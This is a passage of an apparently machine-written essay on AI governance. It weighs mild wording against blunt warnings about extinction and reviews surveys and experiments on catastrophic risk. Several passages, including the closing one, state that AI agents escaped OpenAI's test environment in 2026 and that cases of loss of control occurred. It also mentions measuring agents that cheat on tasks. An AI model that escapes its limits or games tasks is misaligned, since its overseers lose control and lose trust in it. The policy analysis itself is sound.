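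Stix and Maas also described the weaknesses of their proposal. Such an agreement can break down suddenly because nobody has worked out which future questions it covers. It can also cut short a debate that might have led both sides to a better policy. They warned particularly against agreeing on a vague principle, such as a call for developers to ensure responsible AI, instead of a policy such as certification with named safety tests. They called this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" because it discourages open argument and produces no policy. The OECD's principle on robustness comes close to this scenario. The EU's code for the most capable models is more concrete, since a company that signs the safety chapter knows which four risks to assess and what to send to the AI Office.

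### What a foothold could be worth

A foothold is a clause, budget line or office that people can build on later. It could pay off in several ways:

- Legal authority: legislators can add a duty to an existing or unfinished law faster than they can pass a new one, as they did with systemic risk in the AI Act.
- Trained staff: an office that tests models for help with cyberattacks already employs people who could test for loss of control.
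- Testing methods: a way to count how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks can become part of an assessment of catastrophic risk.
- A clause ready to be strengthened: NIST's stop clause has no threshold and nobody to enforce it, but a legislature could supply both.

Whether a foothold is better than a blunt demand depends on how likely it is to be strengthened later. Suppose that a strong clause naming loss of control would reduce risk by 10 units and has a 20 per cent chance of acceptance, while a mild clause would reduce risk by 1 unit and has an 80 per cent chance. Asking for the strong clause reduces risk by 2 units on average, and asking for the mild one reduces it by 0.8 if the clause is never strengthened. If an accepted mild clause has a probability *q* of later becoming the strong one, asking for it reduces risk by an average of 0.8 × (1 + 9*q*) units, which is more than 2 once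 *q* exceeds one in six.

Critics who warn of safety-washing are in effect claiming that *q* is small, while supporters of a foothold think it is larger because the law, staff and tests are already in place. The calculation leaves out the chance for campaigners to try again if they fail to get the strong clause. That chance favours the blunt demand if a refusal does no lasting damage.

### The advice to say "extinction"

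Some people who accept the danger think mild wording is self-defeating. In the 2025 MIRI essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares urged people in AI policy to tell officials what they actually believe, including that AI could kill everyone. Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues that listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed by a claim and take it less seriously. At one dinner, the boldest claim the other guests made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The elected official at the table was more worried that self-improving AI could wipe people out, and thought this might start within three years.

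Soares argues against modest first steps by citing SB 1047, a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. One of its drafters concluded that a slightly weaker version might have survived. Soares concluded that politicians saw only rules that would help established companies against new ones, and didn't recognize the bill as a response to a threat of extinction, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. If Soares is right, a mild clause can do harm by making the warning behind it look insincere. Soares admits that the episode fits both explanations.

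Reactions to the book supplied newer evidence. Soares thought the authors had approached seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. When Soares wrote the essay, no member of Congress who had praised the book privately was willing to endorse it publicly. That reluctance matters because passing a law takes public votes.

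ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has tried blunt language on a larger scale. García Martínez (2025) reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the British parliamentarians she had briefed since late 2024 publicly supported a statement containing the word "extinction". MPs and staff who saw the wording early on had predicted that nobody would sign it. By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had, according to her update, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Gaining supporters became easier after the first 40 or 50, because they introduced their colleagues. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) put the success rate at about one in two.

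These results disprove the prediction that nobody would sign, but they are weaker evidence that blunt language works better than mild language. The lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, so they were probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. García Martínez doesn't describe a comparison group that heard a milder pitch, and also attributes the growing interest to the spread of deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

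IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* links lawmakers' focus on AI to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, and Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. ControlAI has also briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, so the effect of the briefings is hard to separate from that of the incidents.

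The British statement is also milder than its mention of extinction suggests. Its opening sentence reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The rest praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligence would compromise security, and asks the government to deliver the binding rules it promised. A parliamentarian could sign mainly to support those rules, so the statement is a fairly good example of the agreements that Stix and Maas recommended. A supporter later submitted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Its definition of superintelligent AI, as quoted by Andrea, mentioned national security and escape from human oversight, but not extinction.

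A campaigner can therefore speak plainly about the worst case in meetings and still gain a foothold in government by accepting milder wording in the law, provided that wording keeps what matters. García Martínez compares a policy to a building, where some parts carry the load and others are decoration, and advises conceding only the decoration. By that standard, the EU's expert group gave up something important when it removed the reason for worrying about AGI.

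### Reasons for leaving catastrophe out

Klöver and Fanta named Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi as the members who threatened to leave the EU's expert group over the long-term passage, but did not report their reasons. Floridi's *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, published a month after the final guidelines, defended them without mentioning AGI. More than 70 sets of AI principles already existed, and Floridi worried that companies would choose whichever best justified what they were already doing. He argued that the guidelines would prevent this by providing a common vocabulary and a benchmark for what counts as trustworthy, and that they could also inform later laws.

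A benchmark has to let people judge whether a particular system passes, which is a possible reason for leaving out remote dangers, although Floridi does not draw this conclusion. A bank can check whether its credit model keeps proper records, but nothing about that model could pass or fail a requirement on self-improving AGI. This is a good reason to keep AGI off a checklist, but a weaker one for removing it from a general discussion of risks. Floridi also rejected "innovate first, fix later" and cited climate change as a lesson in planning ahead, and this case for caution could apply equally to long-term risks from AI.

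Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, explain more fully why safety work should start from real cases. They took three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with an imaginary robot, and compared them with what had happened when companies used AI:

- Safe exploration: in 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. Managers had a way to check on operators but rarely used it, and investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the system but had come to rely on it too much.
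- Negative side effects: Netflix released customers' private records to improve its recommendations. The harm fell on people with little influence over the decision, which is different from a designer making an innocent mistake.
- Scalable oversight: a cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million over five years on IBM's Watson. IBM had trained it on guidelines and journal articles instead of patient records, and it could not adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer.

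In both car crashes a safety feature existed and people failed to use it. An official who had required manual controls or operator monitoring would have found both in place. Raji and Dobbe conclude that a "theoretical or speculative model can only go so far" and that safety rules should be based on case studies and consultation with the people affected.

This is a strong argument about method, but it does not show that catastrophic risks are unreal, a question Raji and Dobbe do not discuss. It also counts against the imaginary office robot as much as against superintelligence. Its weakness is that rules based on past cases come too late for the first case of a new kind, which matters most if that case could be a disaster. By late 2026, however, some cases of loss of control had occurred. An investigator could examine the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment as Raji and Dobbe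 examined the Uber crash, asking who was supposed to be watching and whether they were.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) made a related criticism of the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The report's experts classed loss of control as a malfunction, alongside bias and unreliability, and focused on technical remedies. Dobbe again wanted attention to the whole system around a model, including its operators and managers. Dobbe's own concerns include ecological crises and attacks on democracy, so the objection is to the technical framing of danger rather than to considering large-scale harm.

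### One field of safety

The dispute about what to leave out assumes that people can separate catastrophic harms from other harms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reject a sharp separation. They define AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy, weapons and autonomous systems. They argue against two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and another that makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering. They think a good definition should explain what established safety research has in common and help reduce harm.

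The catastrophe-only definition does poorly on both counts. Most technical safety research uses existing models, and the causes of small and large harms overlap. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Under this definition, researchers studying present models also have to argue that their results will carry over to future ones. In practice, only people who already believe in the catastrophic risk make that argument, so the definition excludes other people. It could also help companies talk about safety while resisting rules on their current products.

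The engineering definition also leaves out important work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the example of research on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to act in ways that harm people, a question that engineering methods alone cannot settle. The shutdown argument is part of this research. A framework written only in terms of reliability therefore has little room for one of the main reasons people began to worry about AI.

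Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that catastrophic risk would lose priority in a broader field. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and that people would compare projects by how much harm each prevents. They suspect that work on catastrophe would not rank above other work.

That comparison is hard to make. Suppose one project would certainly prevent 50 deaths from faulty medical software, and another would slightly reduce the chance of an accident that kills a million people. If the reduction is one in a million, the second project saves one life on average. If it is one in ten thousand, it saves 100. The ranking depends on the size of the reduction, which nobody can measure, and an official who has to justify spending will probably choose the medical software. Broad frameworks can therefore lose catastrophic content even when nobody wants to exclude it.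 But the definition doesn't justify excluding it, because it counts catastrophe as one harm among others.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody builds AGI. If that is right, a rule against disinformation could slightly reduce catastrophic risk without mentioning it. The paper proposes mechanisms but leaves their likelihood to later research.

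### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

A common practical reason for leaving out catastrophic risk is that attention is limited. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and asks in reply why people should not care about both. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee similarly thought that fears for human existence should not distract policymakers. It considered those fears exaggerated, but it could not rule out catastrophe and noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

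In one version of the claim, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did increase investment, people would not necessarily pay less attention to present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all from the United States except 1,500 from Britain in the second study. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated what AI could do and,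 in the later studies, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

If the distraction claim were true, people who read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on those ratings. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

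| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1 to 10 | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occur, 1 to 10 | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Only the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact fits the distraction claim. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not appear again in the larger third study. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but people still considered immediate harms more likely.

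This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that people who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias. But participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, whereas officials hear the same arguments for years. It is also easier for a person to worry about both problems than for an office to fund work on both. If an institute with 100 researchers moves ten from bias to loss of control, it has ten fewer people working on bias unless its budget grows. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

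Evidence from governments is thin and mixed. The British institute dropped bias to focus on crime and national security, so talk of extinction is not an obvious cause of that change. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April 2026 where discussion turned to fears of destruction. Members also raised chatbots' handling of sensitive government data and the use of AI to make pornographic images of real people, so at least on that occasion, discussion of extreme risk did not prevent discussion of other harms.

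### How realistic the risks look in 2026

The stronger argument for leaving catastrophic risks out is that they are unrealistic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 types of AI risk. From September to November 2025, they used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. For each risk in their own area, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

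They did this once assuming governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming practical, cost-effective countermeasures. The table shows the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
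| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With countermeasures, all 24 still had at least a 5 per cent chance. Environmental harm and inequality stayed above 10 per cent, along with dangerous capabilities, weapons and concentrated power. This supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini, because the panel saw possible catastrophes in what people usually classify as social harms.

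The study defines catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and a severe cyberattack could cause it without killing anyone. The experts did not estimate each kind of catastrophe separately, so the 21.5 per cent is not the probability of a million deaths.

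The probabilities also cannot be combined as if the risks were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask about the total probability and the risks are probably connected.

An average can also hide disagreement. If four-fifths of a panel say 5 per cent and the rest say 85 per cent, the average is 21 per cent, although nobody believes that figure. Experts in the study disagreed most about the extreme outcomes. They may also have been more worried than their colleagues, since only 20 per cent of the people whose invitations the researchers could track took part. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates for 2030, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but they used stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths.

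A survey of this kind can show that many informed people take the risks seriously, which makes the risks hard to dismiss as a fringe concern. But there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the experts' estimates against, so the survey cannot establish that they are right. The researchers also did not ask which countermeasures would work, so the results do not show that naming catastrophe in a framework would make one less likely.

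The development of AI is better evidence on some of the narrower questions. AI systems escaped in 2026, and AI is doing a growing share of AI research, so nobody can reasonably call it unrealistic that an AI system might act outside its limits or help to build its successor. But the escapes caused nothing close to mass death, and people still dispute how far such behaviour could go in more capable systems.
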